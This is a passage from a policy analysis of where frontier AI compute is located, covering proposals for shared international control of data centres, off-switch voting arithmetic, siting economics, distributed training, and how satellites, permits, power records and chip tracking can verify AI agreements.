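Votes are based on investment, and the United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Most questions need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes. Stopping one of the project's own training runs isn't listed as a major decision, so the United States could also decide that alone, unless another founder used a kill switch.

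The two-thirds rule may also restrain the United States less than it seems. Companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the organisation counted only voting shares, the American portion would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, enough for the United States to pass a major decision alone. The proposal's summary closes this gap by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty omits both that condition and the kill switches.

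Forethought includes the kill switches in case the United States seizes the data centres once AGI exists. It also suggests encrypting the weights so that nobody can read them unless six of the nine founders agree. Shamir's secret sharing can do this. The project draws a random polynomial curve of degree five whose height at zero is the secret key, and gives each founder one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five points fit every possible key equally well.

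This would protect stored weights well, but running a model normally requires decrypting them. If American forces took over a data centre while the model was running, they might find a usable copy in the machines' memory. The founders would then have to rely on the kill switches, and whoever held the building would have time to look for ways around them. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse the switches. It offers a milder alternative, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If the founders divided the chips in proportion to their shares, the other eight could together destroy about 22%, and the United States would keep the rest.

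A joint project also risks spreading the technology to more countries. *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* suggests limiting this risk through a small membership and strict security rules, and points out that member countries would have less reason to build their own frontier AI. Forethought's author has become more hesitant about a joint project, partly because commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI safe.

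**The coalition of hosts.** Phillips-Robins and colleagues' main aim is to keep democracies ahead of China rather than to restrain the United States. Each government in the coalition would tax, regulate and inspect the data centres on its own territory. They argue that this is easier with a company that has sunk money into buildings there than with one that serves customers from another continent. Members could also agree on common rules for reporting incidents and recognise each other's safety tests.

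No member could switch off another's data centres. In a crisis, responsibility would fall on whichever governments were able and willing to act. If the United States took over a site on its own soil, its partners could protest, retaliate, or withhold the compute they hosted. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the power to withhold compute to the influence of oil exporters, and think even a single-digit share of world supply would give a country leverage if it could credibly take that share offline. Such a threat might win concessions on access or prices, but it is unlikely to stop a government that believes it is about to gain a decisive military advantage.

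The forum proposal would move most frontier compute to a few remote, monitored sites, where an international body would supervise all advanced AI development and monitor how people used the resulting models. The body could punish violations in stages, first by restricting a country's access to the best models and eventually by cutting its computing power. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could trigger off-switches built into the hardware, even if the body objected. This low threshold should prevent a majority from protecting a dangerous project.

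Of the three proposals, this one gives outsiders the most power over a host state, but it also depends on the most conditions being met. The off-switches would have to withstand tampering by a government that physically controls the chips. If they failed, the only remaining remedy would be to attack the site, which would be extraordinarily risky against a nuclear-armed host. A body with the authority to concentrate the world's compute could also become the threat it was meant to prevent, so the proposal leaves the switches with the members.

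### A veto for five governments

The value of a shared off-switch depends on how many governments must agree to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five governments oversee a site and vote independently on whether to halt work there. If someone misuses the site, each government has a 60% chance of recognising the problem and voting to halt. If the work is harmless, each still has a 10% chance of voting to halt, through error or self-interest.

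| Votes needed to halt | Misuse by a company halted | Misuse by the host halted | Harmless work halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's vote only | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 99% | 97% | 41% |
| Any two of five | 91% | 82% | 8% |
| Any three of five | 68% | 48% | 1% |

The middle column assumes the host never votes against itself, so only the other four governments can vote against it. If any one government can halt the work, almost no misuse gets through, but about two in five harmless projects stop as well. If three must agree, almost no harmless projects stop, but about half of the protection against the host is lost. Requiring two votes looks like a sensible compromise. Even the three-vote rule is better than leaving the decision to the host on every measure in the table.

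The same arithmetic suggests that Forethought's decryption rule is a better safeguard than its kill switch. If any of the nine founders could use the kill switch alone, they would halt 61% of harmless projects. Decrypting the weights takes six founders, so any four can block it by refusing. At the same error rates, four or more would refuse in fewer than 1% of harmless cases, but in 83% of cases where the United States was the culprit.

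Real governments don't vote independently. Suppose that two of the other four depend on the host for their defence or their AI and always side with it. The one-vote rule would then still halt 84% of the host's misuse, but the two-vote rule would halt only 36% and the three-vote rule none. Governments may also threaten a halt to win a larger share of the profits. One way to limit the damage is to require more votes for more drastic measures, so that a single government can order a week's pause but destroying chips takes broad agreement.

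### Data centres on allied soil

A more modest way to share control is for American companies to build some of their data centres in allied countries. Supporters argue that this would make it harder for the United States to break its commitments. If the United States had promised not to train a certain kind of model, the host country could monitor the local site, by agreement or by spying, and cut the power if it found a violation. The host might also demand a share of the benefits, such as guaranteed access to the best models.

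A government that hosts some of its compute in allied countries could still do the forbidden work at home. Suppose that the United States keeps three-quarters of its usable compute at home and loses the rest when it breaks its promise. A project that would have taken twelve months with all of the compute would then take sixteen. If half of the compute were abroad, as in Forethought's plan, it would take twenty-four. A year's delay could matter a lot if others used it to respond, but a four-month delay may matter little. Allied hosting is therefore a weak restraint unless a large part of the compute moves abroad.

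A site on allied soil may also be off limits to the ally's own regulators. Sceptics cite Pine Gap, a joint American and Australian signals base near Alice Springs, as an arrangement in which the host country gives up some say over what happens on its territory. An agreement to build such a site would have to specify who may enter, what they may measure and who controls the power supply.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) counts the host country's leverage as a risk to the United States. Local law might force a company to disclose data or change how it operates. A host could also exploit American dependence during a diplomatic dispute, and moving the data centres elsewhere would be expensive. Brookings asks which kinds of work could go to which countries, and under what conditions, rather than concluding that these risks rule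 out foreign sites. Placing more valuable work abroad gives the ally more power to hold the United States to its promises, but it is also something Washington is less likely to allow.

A host government may also lack the competence to use its leverage well. It can cut off the electricity without understanding what the chips are doing, and if it can't tell a forbidden training run from an ordinary one, it will have little idea when to do so. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that hosting a data centre doesn't automatically give a government control over the models that companies train there, and that a locally running model soon falls behind without updates from its developer.

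The ability to evaluate AI systems matters even more when several governments vote. If each of the five recognises misuse by a company only 30% of the time and wrongly objects to harmless work 20% of the time, a three-vote rule would halt just 16% of misuse, compared with 30% if one such government decided alone. A majority improves on a single judge only if each judge is right more often than not. If one objection were enough, the five would halt 83% of misuse but also 67% of harmless work. Adding governments that can't evaluate AI systems therefore mostly adds ways to obstruct.

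Allies could learn to judge frontier AI systems by building their own. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that "bridge powers" pool their training and research, with CERN and Airbus as precedents. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also argue for a multinational partnership. The members would have something to fall back on if the United States cut them off, but they would start with very little hardware.

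## Whether frontier compute will stay in a few large American sites

Both sides base their arguments on the current distribution of AI compute, with nearly three-quarters of the world's total in the United States. That distribution could change within a few years because companies are adding hardware so fast. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions to global AI capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, 60% of the compute in existence a year from now will have been added during that year. If the United States has 72% today and only half of the new chips go there, its share would drop to 59% after one year and 54% after two. The American share in 2028 therefore depends mainly on where companies build next.

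### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy built a financial model to compare countries as places to build data centres. In the model, a large technology company builds a 100 MW data centre in one of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom or the United States. The model adds up twelve years of costs and revenues and the business's remaining value at the end, all discounted at about 6% a year. The company either waits for a grid connection or runs gas turbines on site until it gets one, and the published results average the two cases.

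An American data centre of this kind is worth about $10 billion over its life. Phillips-Robins and colleagues then changed one assumption at a time.

| Change | Value lost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay in opening | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
| Hotter climate, so more cooling | 60 |

Electricity costs under 5% of annual revenue in the model, so its price matters less than a delay, which postpones nearly all the income. Most of the capital goes on chips and servers, which have similar prices everywhere. The $543 million is mostly the effect of discounting, since receiving $10 billion one year late at a 6% discount rate costs $566 million. A delay probably costs a frontier developer more, because a company that gets its chips earlier can also train better models earlier and win customers with them.

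The ranking of countries therefore follows building speed closely. The UAE ranks first and takes about 22 months from project approval to first operation. The United States ranks second and takes 24. Britain takes 34 months and South Korea 40, while Germany ranks last at 42. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If they took nine months less, it would rank first.

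That fall reflects small differences in value between countries. A year's delay lowers the data centre's value by about 5.5%, so Finland, Canada and India must already be within 5.5% of the United States. The UAE's lead is only 3.5%, and it rests largely on Epoch AI's forecast for a single unfinished project, Stargate UAE. A 5% rise in revenue would add 8.5% to the value of a data centre anywhere, which is more than a company could gain by moving from the United States to the best location in the table.

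The hypothetical data centre also has less than a tenth of the power of Colossus 2. Most costs grow in proportion to size, but on-site gas turbines, which save American developers a year or more, work well at hundreds of megawatts and become difficult to use at several gigawatts. The model therefore better predicts where companies will build ordinary AI data centres than where they will build the next record-breaking campus.

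### Why cheap electricity attracts so little compute

The World Bank paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026) covers many more countries and reaches a different conclusion about what holds them back. It treats computing as a service that 85 countries could export. Buyers in the model prefer the cheapest supplier after allowing for two costs of buying from abroad: latency, which is the delay while data travels, and a "sovereignty premium", which grows with the buyer's distrust of the seller's government.

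Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of a unit of computing, so production costs differ by only 12% to 20% between countries. Even modest distrust can outweigh such a small advantage. Kyrgyzstan is potentially the cheapest producer, but it has 5 MW of capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries, although their costs are mid-range. Here too, financing costs matter more than electricity costs. If a local operator pays ten percentage points more for capital than a big American company, each GPU-hour costs $0.29 more, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest countries.

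Lokshin concludes that poorer countries lack institutional credibility, which includes stable regulation, enforceable rules on data, dependable power contracts and good relations with the buyers' governments. Phillips-Robins and colleagues could not have found this, because they assume the same revenue and the same cheap finance in all ten countries. The two results are compatible, since compute stays out of Germany because construction is slow and out of Kyrgyzstan because its institutions are distrusted. If building in the United States became slow, the compute would probably go to a handful of rich or well-connected countries. A few more host governments would then have some leverage, but compute would still be far from evenly spread across the world.

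### The next giant campuses

The computing capacity of the largest site doubles about every seven months. It has grown 18-fold in a little over two years, from 80,000 H100e at a Google campus in August 2024 to about 1.5 million at Colossus 2. Electrical power doubles more slowly, every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would likely be possible by 2030, and two had passed 1 gigawatt by late 2026.

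The largest campuses now under construction are all American too. This is how big Epoch AI expects them to become.

| Campus | Planned IT power (MW) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 2,263 | 2028 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle) | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,531 | 2027 |

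Under these plans, the record will grow more slowly. Fairwater Wisconsin should be complete in the second quarter of 2028, with 1.8 times the power that Colossus 2 has now. At the past rate, the record would have more than tripled by then. Someone could still start a bigger campus, but even the fastest builders take well over a year to build a site of this size on empty land.

China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, so it could in principle build campuses as large, but it lacks the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that it made only 1% to 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 (counting chips by American designers as American) and would make 1% to 2% as many in 2026. Three of the sixty or so largest AI data centres operating or under construction in July 2026 were Chinese (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest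 AI data centers*).

### Obstacles in the United States

The worst bottleneck is the grid. A new power source took an average of five years to connect to the American grid in 2023, compared with less than two in the early 2000s. Connecting a new data centre typically takes one to three years, and up to seven in Northern Virginia. Operators expect to generate power on site at about 30% of planned American data centres, but this is mostly a stopgap. It costs more than grid power, and one of the largest turbine manufacturers is sold out through 2028.

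Grid queues push companies from one part of the United States to another, but not necessarily abroad, where the wait is often longer (five to seven years in Britain and up to ten in the Netherlands). In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the electricity that six large companies' data centres would need in 2030 with each region's generating capacity. Their stress index exceeds 0.25, their warning level, in Oregon and Ireland, is near or above it in Virginia, and stays below 0.10 in Texas. They project that fewer than ten regions will account for nearly two-thirds of demand. Their totals are probably too low, since even their highest scenario has these companies' electricity use growing only about 2.5-fold between 2024 and 2030. The contrast between Texas and Virginia is more believable, and it fits the number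 of new AI sites in Texas.

Political opposition could have a larger effect. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on building AI data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the moratorium is unlikely to take effect, but they describe the opposition behind it as a "genuine political groundswell" and warn that local resistance and lawsuits can delay projects for years.

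The effect of a moratorium depends heavily on which level of government imposes it. If a county or state does, the developer can look for a site in the next one, so compute spreads out within the country and the American share hardly changes. A national moratorium would remove that option. In their model, if enough states resisted to add a year to the typical project, four of the other nine countries would become better places to build than the United States.

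### Projects in the Gulf, Europe and Asia

The Gulf states have the most ambitious plans outside the United States and China. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) reports that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity. That is about a quarter of the world's current capacity, but most of it would arrive around 2030 or later, when the world total will be far larger.

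Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 owns and OpenAI will use, is the furthest along. It is the first gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and construction began in mid-2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the first 250,000 H100e to start running in December 2026 and the total to reach 2 million by January 2028. Its data at that point included no public confirmation that the first chips were running. Even if everything goes to plan, the site would do little to change where the world's compute is located. The world had very roughly 40 million H100e in the second half of 2026. At 2.5-fold growth a year, it would have well over 100 million by January 2028, and Stargate UAE would hold less than 2% of that.

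Saudi Arabia is further behind. Its state-backed company Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI's June 2026 list of large sites built or under construction includes none in Saudi Arabia, though it may omit early work.

These plans survived the Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres in March 2026, at least officially. Soliman reports that Gulf officials intended to press on and that the investment company Brookfield had confirmed a $20 billion partnership in Qatar. He also reports that some big American technology companies were waiting to see how the war would end. His account relies partly on private conversations with people with reason to sound confident. In the Phillips-Robins model, a short war that delays projects by six months and raises insurance and shipping costs would put the UAE 1.7% behind the United States. A long war that delays projects by a year would put it 7.8% behind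 and in sixth place.

Europe has moved more slowly. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its AI "gigafactories", large publicly supported computing centres. A year later it had not issued the formal call for proposals, and construction had not begun. Stargate Abilene in Texas received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by December. Private projects in Europe are moving faster than the gigafactories. Epoch AI expects a campus in Sines, Portugal, to grow from 32,000 H100e in April 2026 to 470,000 by September 2027. Its user is Microsoft, so the campus will add a European host government but not a European AI developer.

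The largest site outside the United States on Epoch AI's June list is a campus in Nusajaya, Malaysia. It had about 280,000 H100e in April 2026, twice as many as the largest Chinese site on the list.

Companies have two other reasons to build near customers. Some governments require them to keep certain data inside the country, which means processing it there. Distant data centres also respond more slowly. Soliman puts the round trip for a request from South Asia at 25 to 40 milliseconds to the Gulf and 150 to 200 to the American east coast. A tenth of a second matters in spoken conversation or when steering a machine, but hardly at all when an AI agent works on a task for an hour. Both reasons apply to inference but hardly to training, so frontier models could run all over the world while companies keep training them in the United States. The governments that host inference would then have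 some control over how people use a model, but little over whether anyone trains it.

### How distributed training works

The map of large campuses also matters less if one training run can use several of them. Training changes a model's weights in a long series of small steps. At each step the chips divide a batch of data between them, and each one calculates a gradient, a list of the adjustments to the weights that would reduce the model's errors on its part of the data. The chips then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment. With M groups of chips, gradients g₁ to g_M, current weights θ and a step size η, the simplest version of the rule is

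new θ = θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M.

Without the averaging, the M groups would end up with M different models, each trained on a fraction of the data. But the averaging makes every chip wait for the slowest connection. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) explains that this is why companies normally train a large model in one data centre.

One of two ways around the problem is to keep exchanging gradients at every step and pay for an extremely fast link. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through an example in which 23 sites in the eastern United States, with 10 gigawatts between them, train a model of 72 trillion weights in 100 days. Each step takes about 4.8 seconds, so to keep the slowdown under 5% the sites must finish each exchange in about a quarter of a second. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometre of optical fibre,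 or 24 milliseconds for the 4,800 km network. That leaves about 0.2 seconds to send the gradients, which requires a capacity of 6 petabits per second, 30 times that of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that this would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings.

The other way is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps. The sites then average the total changes in their weights, and all start again from the result. If H is 100, the sites communicate a hundredth as often, so they can be far apart and use a much slower link. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes training somewhat less efficient, and the inefficiency grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as having a third less compute.

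In a newer version, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, sites also don't have to wait for each other, because a central program combines the updates from whichever sites are ready. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year on average, which means one failure every 13 seconds. The chips spent 40% of their time on useful work when run as a single group and 86% when divided into 16 independent groups. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. In one, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google trained a model of 12 billion weights across four American regions over ordinary internet-speed links, and it was as good as one trained at a single site.

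### Companies linking their own campuses

The largest companies have begun to train models across multiple buildings, and some have linked distant campuses. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta expects to need millions of GPUs, more than any single place can power, and has therefore tested connections of up to 500 km using spools of fibre. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

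Microsoft has publicly gone furthest in linking distant campuses. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) announced in November 2025 that the company had connected its new campus near Atlanta to the one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the work is spread out because of the availability of land and power, and mentions 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre. The announcement describes what the network is for but does not name a model that Microsoft has trained across both campuses.

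Epoch AI expects companies to keep preferring one big campus over several linked ones where they can get enough power. Links between sites can fail, each site needs its own permits, and a future training method might need faster communication than any long-distance link allows. Epoch thinks linked campuses will become the normal choice only for projects above about 10 gigawatts, with each site still using hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts.

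A training run on linked campuses still has one owner and usually one host government, so a regulator can request records from one company and locate every site. But inspectors at a single campus would see only part of the run. If the system can continue without one of its sites, as Google's is designed to, cutting the power at that site no longer stops the training. Data centres on allied soil already place only limited restraint on the United States, and this weakens it further.

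### Training over many small sites

Some developers instead want to train models across small data centres and even home computers owned by many people. If frontier models were trained this way, all the kinds of concentration described earlier would decline together, and proposals that depend on watching a few big sites or dealing with a few big companies would be much less effective.

Decentralized training over the internet is a long way from matching the largest frontier training runs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. That compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, and at those rates it would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long. The methods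 could probably work at a much larger scale, but volunteers and small firms would have to assemble an enormous amount of hardware. The biggest volunteer computing project in history could have managed a training run on the scale of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Using many sites is also inefficient. Extrapolation from small experiments suggests that 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as a single site to train an equally good model.

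A company that can afford its own campuses has little reason to accept such losses. Rules aimed at large sites will therefore probably keep covering frontier models for the rest of the decade, but the models they don't cover will become steadily more capable.

### Which kinds of concentration are rising

Ownership is becoming more concentrated. The five largest owners were already gaining share, and linking campuses favours companies that can afford both gigawatt sites and private fibre networks.

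The concentration of frontier compute by country is roughly stable. All the largest campuses due by 2028 are American, and no foreign project now under construction would change the American share by more than a couple of percentage points. After 2028, the share seems more likely to decline slowly than to rise, given long waits for grid connections and domestic opposition, though a national moratorium could make it fall quickly.

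Individual sites are getting much bigger, but there is still little sign that their share of global compute is growing. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest site, New Carlisle, had 300,000 H100 equivalents, or under 2% of global compute. It later raised its estimate for that month to 470,000, or about 3%. Its current estimate for Colossus 2 is a little under 4%, with a margin of error that includes both earlier percentages.

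Frontier compute in the United States is probably becoming less concentrated by regional grid. The five largest planned campuses are in five different states, none of them Virginia or Texas. As companies learn to train across campuses, they also depend less on any one site or grid, though the same few companies own all the campuses.

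## What inspectors and satellites can see at large and small sites

Epoch AI's open database offers a partial test of whether big sites are easier to monitor. Epoch's staff compile it from public documents and commercial satellite images, and they have no right to enter a data centre or demand its owner's records. A determined government should be able to find at least roughly as much.

### How outsiders measure a data centre

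Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases, then looks for it in satellite images. Sometimes it knows only the county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings there because they looked like those at an Amazon campus they already knew in Indiana.

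Cooling equipment then indicates how big the site is. Nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, and the machines that remove it usually stand outdoors, where researchers can count them. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove from its type, its dimensions and its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

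IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated a total capacity of 210.5 MW for seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Permits are the other main source. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the permit documents usually list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly likely to be much lower.

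Images can also be used to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a data centre in Ajman, in the UAE. On 21 April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete. Images from earlier that month show unfinished foundations, and the steelwork does not look nearly complete until August. At Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI campus in Memphis, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permits for 15. It began removing the extra ones after public complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

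People already knew about both sites. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings can look too ordinary. Even when Epoch AI found one in Mississippi, it relied on a tip about the county.

### What the database covers and misses

When Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100 chips, roughly 15% of the world's AI compute (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 44% of the world's AI compute by mid-September 2026, with 86 sites in several countries, and 46% in early December, with 99 sites.

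The first 13 sites therefore added more than one percentage point each, the next 73 about 0.4, and the latest 13 about 0.15. Some decline was inevitable, because Epoch AI began with the biggest sites and the world total kept growing. The latest increase is also much smaller than the margin of error. Still, we would expect this pattern if a few dozen large sites are easy to find and much of the remaining compute is scattered.

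Epoch AI looks mainly for large, recent sites, so a site missing from its database isn't necessarily hidden. Its cooling model also doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

China is the biggest gap in coverage. Only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map of Epoch AI's data, attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to a lack of building. In November, Huawei's campuses at Horinger and Wuhu and a third site in Ulanqab together had about 182,000 H100e. The estimates given earlier imply that China has 2 to 4 million H100e, so these three sites would hold only 5% to 9% of China's total.

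Chinese sites are large enough to see, and Horinger, at 170 MW, would stand out anywhere. But researchers have fewer documents to go with the satellite images, and Chinese substations often sit inside ordinary-looking buildings. To work out when each building at Horinger started up, Epoch AI looked for coloured smears over the cooling fans, which suggest that the fans were turning, and for details such as water vapour and parked cars. American sites are easy to study partly because they are large and partly because local governments put permits online. Outsiders would know much less about the same campuses in a more secretive country.

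### Where the estimates go wrong

Epoch AI's cooling model has usually produced estimates between 77% and 118% of other available figures. But the researchers adjusted the model using the same reference data, so its errors at new sites are probably larger. Misidentifying equipment can cause even larger errors. At Fairwater Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

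Estimates of compute are less reliable than estimates of power, because images don't show which chips are inside. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, the estimate for Wuhu fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on 6 November 2026, while the estimate of its power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had assumed that the site ran on about 100,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. It now thinks the site has a mixture of chips, including about 84,000 of Nvidia's much weaker H20s. A week earlier, the projection for a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, had dropped from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e after Epoch AI similarly revised its assumption about the chips. An inspector who could enter the sites and read the chip labels would avoid most of these errors.

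### How size affects detection

Supporters of consolidation have published rough judgements about which sites the authorities could find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe physical signs that suggest a similar pattern.

| Size (H100e) | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Can the authorities find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 100 MW or more | Large cooling plant, rows of generators, a substation | Yes, it is hard to hide |
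| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or big chillers, unusual on a building of about 2,000 m² | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Uncertain |
| Below 100 | Below 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on something the size of a shipping container | With difficulty |

The last column contains expert judgements, not measurements. The closest to a measurement comes from Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images, which detected every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four small sites are too few to show where detection starts to fail, and intelligence agencies may do better than a lone researcher. But these figures are based on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

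A satellite's ability to detect a site depends on the site's power and cooling, so a site too small to notice can hold more compute as chips improve. Ten megawatts supports about 4,800 H100e at Horinger's efficiency, but 11,800 at Colossus 2's.

Electricity records might reveal sites that satellites miss. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling use as much power as about 20 American homes, and use it day and night, which few businesses do. Many of the cannabis growers stealing power in British Columbia used about that much. The utility BC Hydro analysed its network data to locate the growers, and cut theft by more than 80%. But some small clusters would not stand out in such records. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the authorities would still need roughly 30,000 physical inspections a year, about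 as many as American workplace-safety inspectors carry out. That is about 300 times the number of sites in Epoch AI's database.

Spreading work over many small sites therefore weakens any monitoring that starts from a list of buildings, and distributed training makes such spreading easier.

### Knowing what the chips are doing

Even at a well-known campus, outsiders often can't tell which company is using the chips, because AI developers and cloud companies keep their rental agreements secret. Satellite images are also taken too rarely to catch a particular training run. Epoch AI has seven high-resolution images of Horinger, and a cluster an eighth of Horinger's size could exceed MIRI's proposed training limit in little more than a day.

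*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats satellite images only as a supplement. It considers how rival states could check each other's use of thousands of chips over several months. Each state would have to show that its declared work followed the rules, that its known data centres were doing no other work, and that it had no hidden ones. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own. How much a layer benefits from having fewer sites depends on which parts of it need the most resources.

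| Layer | How it works | Cheaper with fewer sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | No, the cost is in designing secure chips and replacing insecure ones |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and check it against the declared work | Partly, as more chips need more taps, but more sites need more guards |
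| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing, and inspectors rerun samples of it | Yes, there are fewer places to equip and protect |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | No, the cost hardly depends on the number of sites |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Slightly, because inspectors travel less |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Yes for watching known sites, but hardly for finding hidden ones |

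Large sites could make whistleblowing more effective, even if they don't make it easier. A violation would probably require more accomplices at a campus with hundreds of staff than in a rented basement, and any of them might report it.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. The layers that use chips, taps and sensors will probably remain possible to evade until researchers solve many technical problems. For example, the meter that detected training from its pattern of power use has so far worked only in simulations. In the meantime, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who live near a site and watch it around the clock are expensive, and each site needs its own team, so this stopgap is cheapest with few sites.

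According to Koopmanschap and Barten, both the RAND paper and a 2025 report on verification from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, monitoring devices on and around the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. The Oxford report also includes inspections of chip factories, monitoring of electricity use, and limits on the speed of connections between chips. Factory inspections cost the same however many data centres there are. Connection limits require equipment and checks at every site, so they cost less when there are fewer sites.

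### Tracking chips instead of sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. The supply chain is narrow enough to watch, while covert buildings are hard to find and can operate together as one data centre. An accurate register of chips would be equally useful whether the chips were at one site or spread across many.

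The simplest method is for inspectors to count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure none leave. This is easier with fewer sites. A more advanced method would check roughly where each chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 km away. If a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur were in Beijing, some 4,300 km away, its replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 43 milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence, since the network can also cause delays. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another machine could then answer in the chip's place.

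Location checks of this kind cost about the same however the chips are distributed. Having the chips in fewer countries still helps, because fewer governments have to agree to the scheme. But knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, so a regulator who tracked every chip would still need meters, records or inspectors to find out.

### Chip tracking in Congress

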